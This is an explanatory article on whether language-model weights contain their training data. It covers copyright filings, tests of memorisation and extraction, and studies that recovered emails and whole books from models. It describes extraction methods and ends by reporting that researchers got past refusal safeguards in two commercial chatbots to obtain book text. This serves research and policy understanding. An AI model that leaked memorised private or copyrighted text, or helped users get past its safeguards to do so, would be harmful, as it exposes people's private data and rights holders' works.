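# When do model weights count as containing their training data?

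## What could it mean for model weights to contain a text?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer works through a huge collection of text and adjusts the weights until the model predicts that text well. The developer can then delete the text, and the model will still work. But people have extracted long passages of books and news articles from some models, so there is a dispute about whether the weights contain the text. The answer affects how copyright and privacy law apply to the model and how carefully the file should be guarded.

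AI companies and publishers disputed whether models contain copies of their training data in a public inquiry that the U.S. Copyright Office opened in August 2023. The inquiry drew more than 10,000 comments and led to the agency's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). Google wrote (at pages 3–4 of its filing) that "there is no copy of the training data" in the model. OpenAI wrote (at page 6) that models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and attributed the contrary belief to a "common and unfortunate misperception of the technology". Meta made the same claim in an October 2023 letter, as The Decoder reported. The News/Media Alliance (2023), a publishers' trade body, quoted the Google and OpenAI sentences in its reply and called them misleading or, at best, wishful thinking.

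Three artists had already made the opposite claim in a federal court in California. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), filed that January over the image generator Stable Diffusion, describes a model that "stores a compressed copy of each item in the training dataset". The Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed in November, quotes Emad Mostaque, chief executive of the defendant Stability AI. He told a podcast in 2022 that the makers had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that "can recreate any of those" images.

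Neither claim holds up as stated. OpenAI conceded in a later filing that models can "on rare occasions" memorise training text and output it word for word, which it considered a bug. Contrary to Mostaque's claim, two gigabytes cannot hold 100,000 gigabytes of pictures. So the weights contain some of the training data but not most of it, at least in any ordinary sense of "contain". But that ordinary sense comes from books and filing cabinets, and weights are not much like either.

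### What the weights are

The U.S. Copyright Office explains training with a small example. A company wants to predict its sales from its advertising budget, so it fits a straight line to past records: sales = *a* × advertising + *b*. The two numbers *a* and *b* are the weights. With a hundred months of records, each month slightly affects both numbers, and nobody can recover any one month's sales from them. But if the company has only two months of records, the line passes through both points exactly, and entering either month's advertising figure returns that month's true sales.

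In both cases, the file is two numbers that express a statistical relationship. OpenAI described weights to the Copyright Office in roughly the same way, as expressing statistical relationships. But in one case the numbers summarise the records, while in the other the records can be recovered from them. Calling something a statistical relationship therefore doesn't settle whether it contains the data.

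A language model uses billions of weights to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own index number. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. At each position in a training text, the training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. For example, training on a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England" makes "people" more likely after "There are few". Another book in the same collection may contain "There are few sights", which would make "sights" more likely there and "people" less likely. After many such adjustments, the weights reflect which tokens usually follow which others.

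The training procedure doesn't specify how general a pattern should be. Learning a rule of English grammar improves the model's predictions, and so does learning the exact wording of one paragraph. Both sides of the copyright debate tend to overlook this. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the Copyright Office that training extracts "facts and statistical patterns", while the Association of American Publishers insisted in its *Reply Comments* (2023) that training extracts only an author's exact words and their order. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) give a more sensible account in *The Files Are in the Computer*, in which a learned pattern can be "highly abstract, highly specific, or anywhere in between", and at the specific end the pattern is the training text.

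The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The linguist Noam Chomsky made up the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to be grammatical but meaningless. Giorgio Franceschelli and colleagues tested it on Meta's Llama 3, as the U.S. Copyright Office relates. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20%, and it gave each later word more than 90%. If each word is one token, the chance of getting the rest of the sentence from its first word is at least 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about one in seven. Those words are very unlikely to appear in that order in ordinary English, so the model must have learned the sentence in training.

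Nobody could find a memorised text by opening the weights file, because it contains no letters and no index. Each training step changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and the same weights help predict recipes, court rulings and computer code, so the effects of one sentence are mixed with those of millions of others. In practice, finding out whether a model contains a text means running the model and looking at the probabilities or the output. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, contrast this with a database. They say the weights store relationships between tokens, and for a memorised work those relationships are strong enough that the model could generate it.

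### Memorisation, extraction and membership

Much of the public argument confuses memorisation, extraction and membership. Memorisation means that the weights encode a particular text, in addition to the general patterns of the language. Extraction happens when somebody prompts the model and it outputs the memorised text. Membership means that the text was in the training set.

A text must have been memorised to be extracted, but a memorised text may never be extracted, for example because the company running the model filters its answers. Membership in the training data guarantees neither memorisation nor extraction, and models never reproduce most of their training texts. A chatbot with web search can also reproduce a news article it has just fetched, but this is not extraction and is not evidence of what the weights contain. The U.S. Copyright Office accounts for this case by inferring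 that a text is in the weights only when the model can produce it and neither the prompt nor any other outside input supplied it.

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 and showed GPT-4 continuing *Times* articles for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. OpenAI said the newspaper had misused the system to get them. On that view, the copying happens when a user prompts the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that memorisation happens in training and that the output is a result of it. They count a text as memorised if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific text can be reconstructed from the model, whether or not anyone ever does so.

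*Persistence of memorization*, a post on the law blog TechnoLlama, takes the other side, arguing that models are not storage devices, that memorisation is rare, and that "the proof is in the output". The last point is about evidence, and Cooper and Grimmelmann could accept most of it. They could agree that proving a text is in the weights requires an output and still hold that the text was there before the output was generated.

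### Four tests

So what should "contain" mean? The research literature offers at least four answers, and they are not equivalent.

The most natural meaning is that weights contain a text if the text can come out. If someone types the first line of an article and the model supplies the next three hundred words, most people would say the weights contain those words. (The next section covers how to quantify "can come out".) The economist Tyler Cowen mocked this idea in a passage that Cooper and Grimmelmann quote. He said that if you measure a toothpick finely enough and translate its length into binary and then into English, you can find today's *New York Times* on it. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) likewise points out that people can coerce language models into outputting almost any string, so an output alone needn't be a sign of memorisation.

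The instructions for measuring the toothpick have to be as long as the newspaper, so all the information is in the instructions. This suggests a second test, which the toothpick fails: weights contain a text if they shorten its description. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) proposes a simple version in which a training passage counts as memorised if a much shorter prompt makes the model reproduce it. A five-token prompt that produces a hundred-token passage would pass.

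A finer version uses probabilities. A text with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to pick out, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking out the last four words of Chomsky's sentence would take about 62 bits if every word in a vocabulary of 50,000 were equally likely. With Llama 3 and the first word given, it takes fewer than three bits.

But general knowledge also shortens descriptions, which makes the second test hard to apply. A model that has learned English well will compress even a letter that someone wrote this morning. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) shows what a clean separation of general knowledge from memorisation would look like, using an artificial language whose grammar the experimenters wrote. Each string is six tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of 60, so encoding one by blind guessing takes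 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits. The grammar permits only two million strings, so a model that knew the grammar perfectly and nothing else would need log₂ 2,000,000 = 20.93 bits. If a training string takes fewer bits than that, the extra saving can only come from information about that particular string. Nobody has such a grammar for English. *SoK* (2023), a survey of the field, says there is no clear line between memorisation and generalisation and doesn't try to draw one.

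A third approach avoids the problem by training the model twice, once with the text and once without, and comparing how the two versions behave. If only the first completes a family recipe with smoked paprika, its weights contain something of that recipe. This test requires retraining the model for every text in question. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) traces this leave-one-out definition to the researcher Vitaly Feldman, and adds that people have turned to substitutes because it is prohibitively expensive for large language models.

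Last, one could say that weights contain a text if an observer can tell from the model that the text was in training. Someone holding a private letter might find that the model assigns it a far higher probability than similar letters written after training ended. Researchers call this membership inference. It is the weakest of the four accounts of containing, since it requires only a trace of the text, and a trace can show that the text was used in training even if the text can't be recovered from the weights.

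*TRAP* (2026) argues that these ideas are not really separate, because the definitions and the attacks all compare the model's probability for some tokens with a reference. They differ only in which reference they choose and how they use the result. Extraction, it says, only adds a dependence on the prompt, the sampling method and the number of tries. This seems mathematically right, but people disagree about which reference to use, and that choice changes whether the weights count as containing the text.

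### Three texts that divide the tests

The verdicts below concern three texts: Chomsky's sentence, a hospital's note about one patient that occurs once in the training data, and the copy of a standard software licence in one programmer's project. These verdicts are what one would expect of a typical large model, not measurements.

| Text | Can it come out? | Do the weights shorten it? | Would the model differ without it? | Can an observer tell it was in training? |
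|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomsky's sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes, if every copy went | Yes |
| The patient's note | No | Slightly | Slightly | Perhaps |
| One project's licence notice | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Suppose the model would give the patient's note a probability of 1 in 10⁶⁰ if the note were left out of training, and 1 in 10⁵⁰ if it were included. Even with the note included, nobody will ever see the model produce it by chance. But including that one patient's note shortens its description under the model by about 33 bits. An observer might detect this difference with a good enough estimate of the note's probability under a model trained without it.

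By contrast, the model can recite the licence notice perfectly, but it would do so even if this particular project had never existed, because the same words appear in a vast number of others. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses a definition that captures this difference: a string is *k*-eidetic memorised if it is extractable and occurs in at most *k* training examples. Memorisation is more worrying when *k* is lower. An extractable patient's note would have a *k* of one, while the licence notice's might be in the millions.

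In the table, Chomsky's sentence passes the third and fourth tests only because the question was about its wording, wherever it occurs, while the question for the licence was about one copy. If the question were whether the model contains the licence's wording, both answers would change to yes. Chomsky's sentence is also poor evidence that the model contains his book, since many textbooks quote it. A publisher who wants to show that a model trained on a certain novel has to be careful with famous lines, which are the easiest to extract but prove the least about their source.

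### ZIP files, JPEGs and human memory

The artists' "compressed copy" invites a comparison with a ZIP file. A ZIP file also looks like gibberish in a text editor, so the fact that nobody can read the weights doesn't prove that the text is absent. Unlike the weights, though, a ZIP file lists its contents and returns every one of them exactly. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that the U.S. Copyright Office cites, noted that Stable Diffusion's weights take up 4 gigabytes, while its training images take up around 80,000. The weights therefore average two bytes for each of some two billion images, about enough to store two letters but too little to store a copy of a picture. Particular pictures can still differ from the average, and the same model returned a near-identical copy of one training portrait when prompted with the sitter's name.

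A JPEG is a closer comparison. It stores a photograph as numbers that describe waves and discards some detail, yet everybody still regards the result as a copy. The Copyright Office draws this comparison, and so does a reader's comment under Don't Steal This Blog's *Large Language Models Memorise Their Training Data*, a post arguing the rights holders' case. It is a good answer to the claim that numbers can't be copies, though courts have differed over how far to take it. It fails because all the training texts share the same weights, whereas a JPEG's numbers belong to one picture. The weights may hold one text nearly word for word and another not at all, and a model's output can change from one run to the next, while a JPEG decoder gives the same picture every time.

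That unevenness makes a model more like a person, who may have read a thousand books but can recite only a few poems. The word "memorisation" encourages this comparison, and Lemley and Cooper find the word unfortunate for that reason, since researchers use it as a technical term without intending the comparison. The comparison also fails in practice, because anyone with the weights can compute the probability the model assigns to any passage, and no one can do that with a reader's brain. Weights can also be copied and distributed, unlike a brain. The U.S. Copyright Office reports that people downloaded the weights of one version of Llama 3 more than six million times in a month.

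## How do researchers test whether a text can be extracted?

Researchers usually take a passage they know was in the training data, give the model the first part as a prompt, and check whether the model continues with the rest. They call this discoverable extraction, and developers often report the results when they release a model.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, ran the test on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which are part of a public training dataset called the Pile. They used the first 50 tokens of each email as the prompt and the next 50, roughly 37 words, as the target. The software repeatedly added the model's most probable next token to the prompt until it had generated 50 tokens. This method, called greedy decoding, gives the same continuation every time. An email counted as extracted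 only if all 50 tokens matched the target. Pythia 2.8B, a research model with 2.8 billion weights, reproduced the target for 1.3% of the emails.

Other researchers use different lengths, such as 32 tokens for each part or prompts of up to 500 tokens. The test suits models that simply continue a text. A chatbot may reply to the prompt instead of continuing it, so its failure to reproduce the text is only weak evidence that the weights don't contain it.

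### Why a single continuation undercounts

A continuation fails the test if even one token is wrong, so greedy decoding can miss a passage that the model has memorised well. Hayes and colleagues give an example in which Pythia 12B continued a passage correctly for 36 tokens. The true 37th token was the model's second choice, so greedy decoding picked a different one, and the rest of the continuation diverged from the original. If it had picked the second choice there, it would have reproduced the whole passage, because the true token was the top choice at every other position.

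Many deployed models pick each token at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often, instead of decoding greedily, so the same prompt can produce different answers. When Pythia 12B sampled this way from its 40 likeliest tokens, it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the passage. The passage would appear about once in every six attempts on average, yet it counts as not extracted under the standard test. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B outputs the exact words about one time in seven, but its greedy continuation differs from them slightly.

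### Extraction probability

Hayes and colleagues therefore measure how likely the model is to generate the true continuation. This extraction probability, p, is the product of the continuation's token probabilities, as with Chomsky's sentence.

Nobody has to generate any text to find p. The tester runs the model once over the full 100 tokens and reads off the probability of each true token. If the tries are independent, the chance that n of them all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

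1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Hayes and colleagues checked this formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the counts agreed with it.

Suppose, to keep things simple, that the model gives every token of a 50-token target the same probability.

| Probability of each token | Extraction probability p | Tries for a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 29 |
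| 0.90 | 0.0052 | 446 |
| 0.70 | 0.000000018 | about 130 million |

A model that gives each true token a 70% probability is predicting very well, but in practice no ordinary user would ever extract the passage from it. At 95% per token, a patient user could extract it in a few minutes. Doubling the target's length from 50 to 100 tokens at that same 95% would lower p to 0.006 and raise the number of tries from 29 to 388.

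By this measure, more text is extractable than by the standard test. With unlimited tries, the rate for Pythia 2.8B on the Enron emails reaches a maximum of 9.04%, about seven times the greedy rate. It can't go higher because the model samples only from its 40 most likely tokens at each step, so it can never produce a target that requires any other token. Some of the emails included in the 9.04% have such a small p that luck would explain a successful extraction as well as memorization would.

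Whether a rare success matters depends on the text. A thief looking for credit card numbers can check each candidate by other means, so one hit among many misses is enough. An ordinary user who prompts once or twice will see less than the greedy rate implies. The share of emails with at least an even chance of appearing reaches the greedy rate only after more than 17 tries per email. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. On the Enron emails, Pythia 1B has a higher greedy rate than the similarly sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo has the higher rate once repeated tries count.

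### Memory or good prediction?

A text can have a high extraction probability because the model memorised it or because the text is easy to guess. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, set the threshold for memorisation at 0.1% for 50-token targets, an average of about 87% per token. They defend this threshold with negative controls, running the same test on text that the model cannot have memorised, where any success is a false positive.

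One control used four books published in 2025, after Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 models. Researchers tested about 62,000 overlapping passages from one of these books, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the passage most likely to be extracted had a probability of around 1 in 10 quadrillion, about 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

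Cooper and colleagues also gave Microsoft's Phi 4 the same prompts from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* that they had given Llama 3.1. The book was in Llama 3.1's training data, but Microsoft trained Phi 4 without whole copyrighted books. Extraction from Phi 4 succeeded in only four small areas of the book, which included verses from the King James Bible and a passage from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. Cooper and colleagues think Phi 4 memorised these from other pages that quote them. If so, the successes are evidence that the weights hold those words, but not that Phi 4 trained on the book.

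As a control, Hayes and colleagues used 10,000 unseen emails from a spam-filtering dataset. With 500,000 tries per email, Pythia 2.8B had a 90% chance of producing the true continuation for 0.3% of the unseen emails, against 4.4% of the Enron ones. The gap is large, but emails from a spam-filtering dataset may be easier or harder to guess than office mail. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) requires controls to closely match the tested texts for any claim to be valid. Its experiments also show that short passages are poor evidence, because matched short texts the model hasn't seen pass the threshold often enough to produce many false positives.

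Some studies skip this step. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises a study that measured how much of certain books models reproduce after extra training. The study varied the extra training data but didn't test books that were missing from the original training data, so nobody can tell how much of the reported overlap is false positives.

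### The same model without the passage

The cleanest control is the leave-one-out comparison described earlier. It is too expensive to repeat for every text, but Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, found a way to share the cost among texts. For each of three datasets they took about two million documents and trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of them. Any given document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. They defined its counterfactual memorisation as

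mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

where accuracy is the share of tokens in the document that the model predicts correctly as its top choice.

An old press notice in capital letters scored 0.65, and a news report about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28. Automatically written articles about stock options scored only about 0.04. The models could predict those articles well, but they had seen so many near-identical ones that leaving one out made hardly any difference. The most garbled documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them couldn't learn them. Zhang and colleagues trained their models for 60 passes through the data, far more than developers of large models usually use, so the sizes of these scores don't carry over to a commercial model, though the pattern probably does.

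*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter version, contextual memorisation, in which a text counts as memorised only if the model predicts the text better than it ever could have by learning from the other texts. A fixed threshold, by contrast, would count "Good morning" as memorised.

Another check takes less compute because it needs no retraining. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) compares a target's probability after its own prompt with its average probability after 5,000 random prompts from the training data. "John Doe" may be likely after "The murder was committed by", but it is a common name, so its appearance there is poor evidence of memorisation. In a trial on 50 passages, the results correlated fairly well with counterfactual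 memorisation (0.71). For the largest Llama and OPT models in the study, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the standard approach labels as memorised failed the check. In a set of passages that each occur only once in the Pile, about 40% failed.

These figures may undermine earlier research less than they seem to. The 90% comes from four-token names such as "United States of America", for which extraction was never good evidence. A long licence notice could also easily fail the check because it appears after many kinds of text, even though nobody could work out its exact wording just from knowing English. Tiwari and colleagues measure whether the model ties a text to one particular opening. This helps trace where the model got the text, but a text that fails may still be in the weights word for word.

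### Does the prompt supply the content?

The standard test for whether a book can be extracted requires the tester to already have the book. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) base an objection on this requirement in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*. Researchers got passages of *The Great Gatsby* out of a model by typing in passages from the book, and Getty Images got its trademark out of Stable Diffusion by imitating the grammar of its own captions. They argue that such results show that a model holds information that a determined user with prior knowledge could use to make a copy, which is different from holding a copy.

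Haviv and colleagues would like tests of generative models to work more like a PDF reader. A PDF counts as a copy of a book because any standard reader can open it without prior information about what the book says. An encrypted PDF whose key nobody has contains just as much information but arguably isn't a copy. Haviv and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report what prior knowledge they used in their tests.

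The controls are hard to reconcile with the idea that the prompt supplies the words. The prompt contains the 50 tokens before the target and, except by coincidence, none of the target itself. If the prompts from Coates's book supplied the content, they should have worked on Phi 4 too, and longer prompts should have helped with unseen books. Cooper and colleagues tried prompts of 25 to 800 tokens, and the longer ones extracted more of the books that Llama 3.1 70B had trained on. For *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the share extracted stayed at zero at every length, apart from the copyright notice.

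Given its prompt, a passage at the 0.1% threshold takes about 10 bits to pick out. The most predictable passage of the unseen novel, outside the notice and the quotations, took about 50 bits. The prompt and a general knowledge of English were available in both cases, so the 40-bit difference most plausibly comes from information in the weights about the first text in particular.

The objection is stronger as a point about law. Someone who needs half a book to get the other half has gained less than someone who needs only the title, and a court might well consider that difference. Lemley and Cooper accept that the weights encode memorised works, but they still expect courts to find a copy only where extraction is straightforward. The amount of text a user must supply varies widely, and for one *Harry Potter* novel the first few words were enough.

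Researchers who measure extraction are cautious about the word "contain". In a footnote, Hayes and colleagues write that models do not contain "bitwise or code-wise copies" of training data, but that people can sometimes induce them to generate very close copies. That seems right, but it does little to settle whether weights contain a text, because a JPEG can count as containing a photograph without storing a bitwise copy of the original.

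### Charging for the prompt

The compression test described earlier deals with the prompt by counting it as a cost. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* makes this exact with the ratio

compression ratio = tokens in the text ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that yields it

and counts a training text as memorised if the ratio is above 1. The prompt can be anything, including gibberish, as long as the model's greedy continuation is exactly the text. A 50-token prompt that yields a 50-token target only achieves a ratio of 1, so a success on the standard test isn't enough here unless a shorter prompt also works. A prompt that quotes the whole text and asks the model to repeat it fails as well.

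In experiments with Pythia models, the test found no memorisation of 100 strings of random tokens or of sentences from Associated Press stories published after training. Pythia 1.4B had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotations. It had also memorised some Wikipedia sentences, typically stock ones such as "The Burton is a historic apartment building located at Indianapolis, Indiana."

Counting tokens is a rough way to count information. A token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries up to 15.6 bits, which is more than a typical word of ordinary prose needs under a good model. A short, strange prompt could therefore encode a longer, predictable sentence that the model had never seen. The Associated Press result is evidence that this doesn't happen much in practice. The ratio can also mislead when a text follows a rule. A chat model will count to 1,000 on request, which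 gives a very high ratio even if the model hasn't memorised that text. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* sets such cases aside as a grey area.

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so failing to find a short one doesn't prove that none exists. The search for a short prompt also uses the text itself, so the test doesn't fully satisfy Haviv and colleagues. It limits how much the user can put into the prompt, but the user still has to know what to look for.

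### Completing texts that were never in the training data

All these tests depend on being able to tell whether a text was in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that this can be difficult. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then prompted the models with the first 25 tokens of every document and checked whether they produced the next 25. The 1.6-billion-weight model completed 151,598 of these sequences exactly. Liu and colleagues deleted every exact occurrence of the completed sequences, trained new models from scratch on the remaining data, and repeated the test. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

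One deleted sequence, from a website about surnames, contains questions about where the Irish McSweeney family came from and what its coat of arms is. Another contains the same questions, in the same words, about the English Ragsdale family. Deleting the McSweeney sequence leaves the template in the training data under other names, and the prompt supplies "McSweeney", so the model can still complete the sequence. In this case the prompt-contribution objection is partly right, because the weights hold the template and the user provides the rest. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment's design with a model of about one billion weights, likewise found that many of the sequences the model could complete were licences and other boilerplate.

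Liu and colleagues looked up a random selection of the surviving sequences and found near-copies of every one in the training data. They then tried a harsher filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a completed sequence. This removed almost a third of the training data. About 1% of the sequences still survived, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had composed an unseen passage in a more creative way.

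They also produced the effect on purpose. They took a text that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had posted, created up to 2,000 damaged versions by replacing about half the tokens at random, and trained existing models a little further on those versions. Even a model with half a billion weights could then complete the original exactly, though no intact copy was in that extra training data.

This is a problem for definitions based on exact matches. Developers commonly treat a text as part of the training data if the two share a run of n tokens; Meta used n = 8 for Llama 3. If n is small, ordinary phrases make almost everything a match. A large n misses the McSweeney and Karpathy cases, and a developer could truthfully report that a text was absent from the training data while the model reproduces it. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single n works well. It makes more sense to ask whether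 the training data as a whole supplied the wording, including through variants and fragments.

Some people cite these results as reason to doubt extraction as evidence of memorisation too. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* replies that the failure of one procedure doesn't discredit another that has its own matched controls. The reply is convincing for a distinctive page of a novel, because hundreds of other novels don't contain the same page with only a surname changed. It is less help to a publisher whose best evidence is a 25-token copyright notice. Even for the novel, extraction only shows that the training data supplied the words, perhaps through quotations or pirated copies elsewhere on the web. A developer who removes the publisher's own file and retrains from scratch may therefore still end up with a model that can reproduce the page.

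## How much text have models been shown to reproduce?

### The first extractions, 2019 to 2023

Researchers were recovering training data from models years before the lawsuits. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues planted made-up secrets, such as random nine-digit numbers, in the training text of small language models, then recovered some of them from the trained models. In 2021 Carlini and another group of colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of samples from OpenAI's GPT-2, picked 1,800 that looked most like memorised text, and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. In 2023 Carlini's group prompted Stable Diffusion with the captions of 350,000 heavily duplicated training images and obtained near-copies of 109 of them. The same year, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, including a word-for-word passage of slightly over 4,000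 characters.

These studies proved that models memorise some of their training data, but their counts don't measure how much. About a third of the 1,800 GPT-2 samples were memorised, but those samples were chosen because they looked most likely to be. The image study also started with the pictures most likely to be memorised.

### Two hundred books and fourteen models

Cooper and colleagues give much fuller figures for books. They used Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that spread through file-sharing sites and that Meta used to train its Llama models. They drew 4,000 of these books at random and took ten separate 100-token passages from each. They tested the 40,000 passages on 13 open-weight models, splitting each passage into a 50-token prompt and a 50-token target and applying their usual 0.1% threshold. They repeated this with two more random draws. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest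 average rate, about 0.6%, and Phi 4 had the lowest, under 0.2%.

On those numbers, the models seem to contain almost nothing of the books. But the researchers also examined 200 books one at a time, in 14 models. They picked half of the books at random and chose the other half themselves, including works by authors who had sued Meta, popular titles and a few obscure academic books. For each book, they moved the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, so *The Great Gatsby* alone gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. They call the result extraction coverage:

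coverage = characters inside at least one extracted target ÷ all characters in the book

Each character falls inside many targets and counts as covered if any one of them succeeds, so coverage tends to be higher than the average rate for the same text. The table gives coverage for six of the books in five of the models.

| Book | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 1 65B | Qwen 2.5 72B | DeepSeek V1 67B | Pythia 12B |
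|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% | 34.8% | 58.2% | 12.0% | 0.4% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 88.8% | 73.6% | 26.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 81.2% | 67.3% | 30.6% | 12.5% | 1.9% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% | 11.9% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| *Beloved* | 12.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Most of the 200 books had results like those for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Even in Llama 3.1 70B, most had coverage below 2%, and often little could be extracted besides the copyright notice. But the same model had coverage above 80% for the top three books in the table, and for *Pride and Prejudice* and *Frankenstein*. Cooper and colleagues consider all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* memorised. Its coverage is only 81% because the Books3 file also contains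 a foreword and an appendix that the model hasn't memorised.

The ranking of models changes from book to book. Qwen 2.5 72B has more of the *Harry Potter* book than Llama 1 65B does, but less than half as much of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Some of the differences may come from the training data, since the developers of Qwen and DeepSeek haven't disclosed whether they used Books3. But training data can't explain all of them, because Meta trained every Llama model on Books3, and coverage of the *Harry Potter* book still rose from 35% in Llama 1 65B to 96% in Llama 3.1 70B.

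Coverage can also vary widely between books by the same author. Llama 3.1 70B has 14% coverage of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 0.9% of his novel *The Water Dancer* and none of his memoir *The Beautiful Struggle*.

These percentages use a lenient threshold, since a probability of 0.1% means about a thousand tries per passage. For the *Harry Potter* book, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B falls from 96% to 91% at a threshold of 1%, to 75% at 10%, and to 43% at 50%. So for 43% of the book, the model has at least an even chance of reproducing the passage exactly on the first try. For *Sandman Slim*, coverage at the 50% threshold is 0.12%.

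### Low coverage can hide memorised text

A book with low coverage may still be in the weights. When Cooper and colleagues lengthened the prompts for *Beloved* from 50 tokens to 800, its coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from 12.5% to nearly 80%. The weights were the same in both tests, so the lower figure was partly due to the short prompts.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* gets a similar result by lowering the threshold instead. It pairs each of four Books3 books with a book by the same author published after Llama 3.1's training ended. After removing quotations from older works, it sets the threshold at the highest probability the model gives any passage in the newer book. Passages in the older book that exceed this threshold count as memorised. For Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, the threshold was about 10⁻²¹, and 68.5% of the book was above it. With the same model, only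 about 10% of the book was covered at the 0.1% threshold.

Nobody could extract most of that 68.5% by sampling. A 95% chance of producing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would require about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries per second. With 100,000 tries per passage, a user could expect to get 12.3% of the book word for word, or 18.7% allowing up to five different tokens in each passage.

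Depending on the test, Llama 3.1 70B contains a tenth, a fifth or two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*. The highest figure is the least secure because its threshold is just the highest value found in a single comparison book. But 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still exceeds a threshold 100,000 times higher, so the result doesn't depend on borderline passages. The method also doesn't find extensive memorisation in every book. In *Killer Instinct*, another of the four books, only one passage exceeded the original threshold.

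### A whole novel from its first few words

High coverage means that someone who already has a book's text can extract the book from the model in pieces, by using passages from it as prompts. Cooper and colleagues also tried to extract the first *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B in one continuous run. They prompted the model with "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the book's first sentence, and had it continue 50 tokens at a time. They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable, so the same prompt gives the same result every time.

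The model produced a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capital letters and italics, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. The researchers intervened only at the ends of chapters, where the model tended to stop, by inserting the next chapter number.

This is the best answer so far to the objection that the prompt supplies the content. At each step, the model worked from at most the last 3,000 tokens, so the opening words soon dropped out of the prompt. After that, the prompt contained only the model's own output and the inserted chapter numbers. Cooper and colleagues stress that this book is an extreme case, very different from most of the others they tested.

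### Production models

Llama 3.1 70B in these tests was a bare model that continues any text. Commercial chatbots have training and filters meant to stop them from reciting copyrighted books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue. Gemini and Grok continued the text at this first step, but the researchers had to overcome safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1. The researchers supplied no more of the book after the opening.

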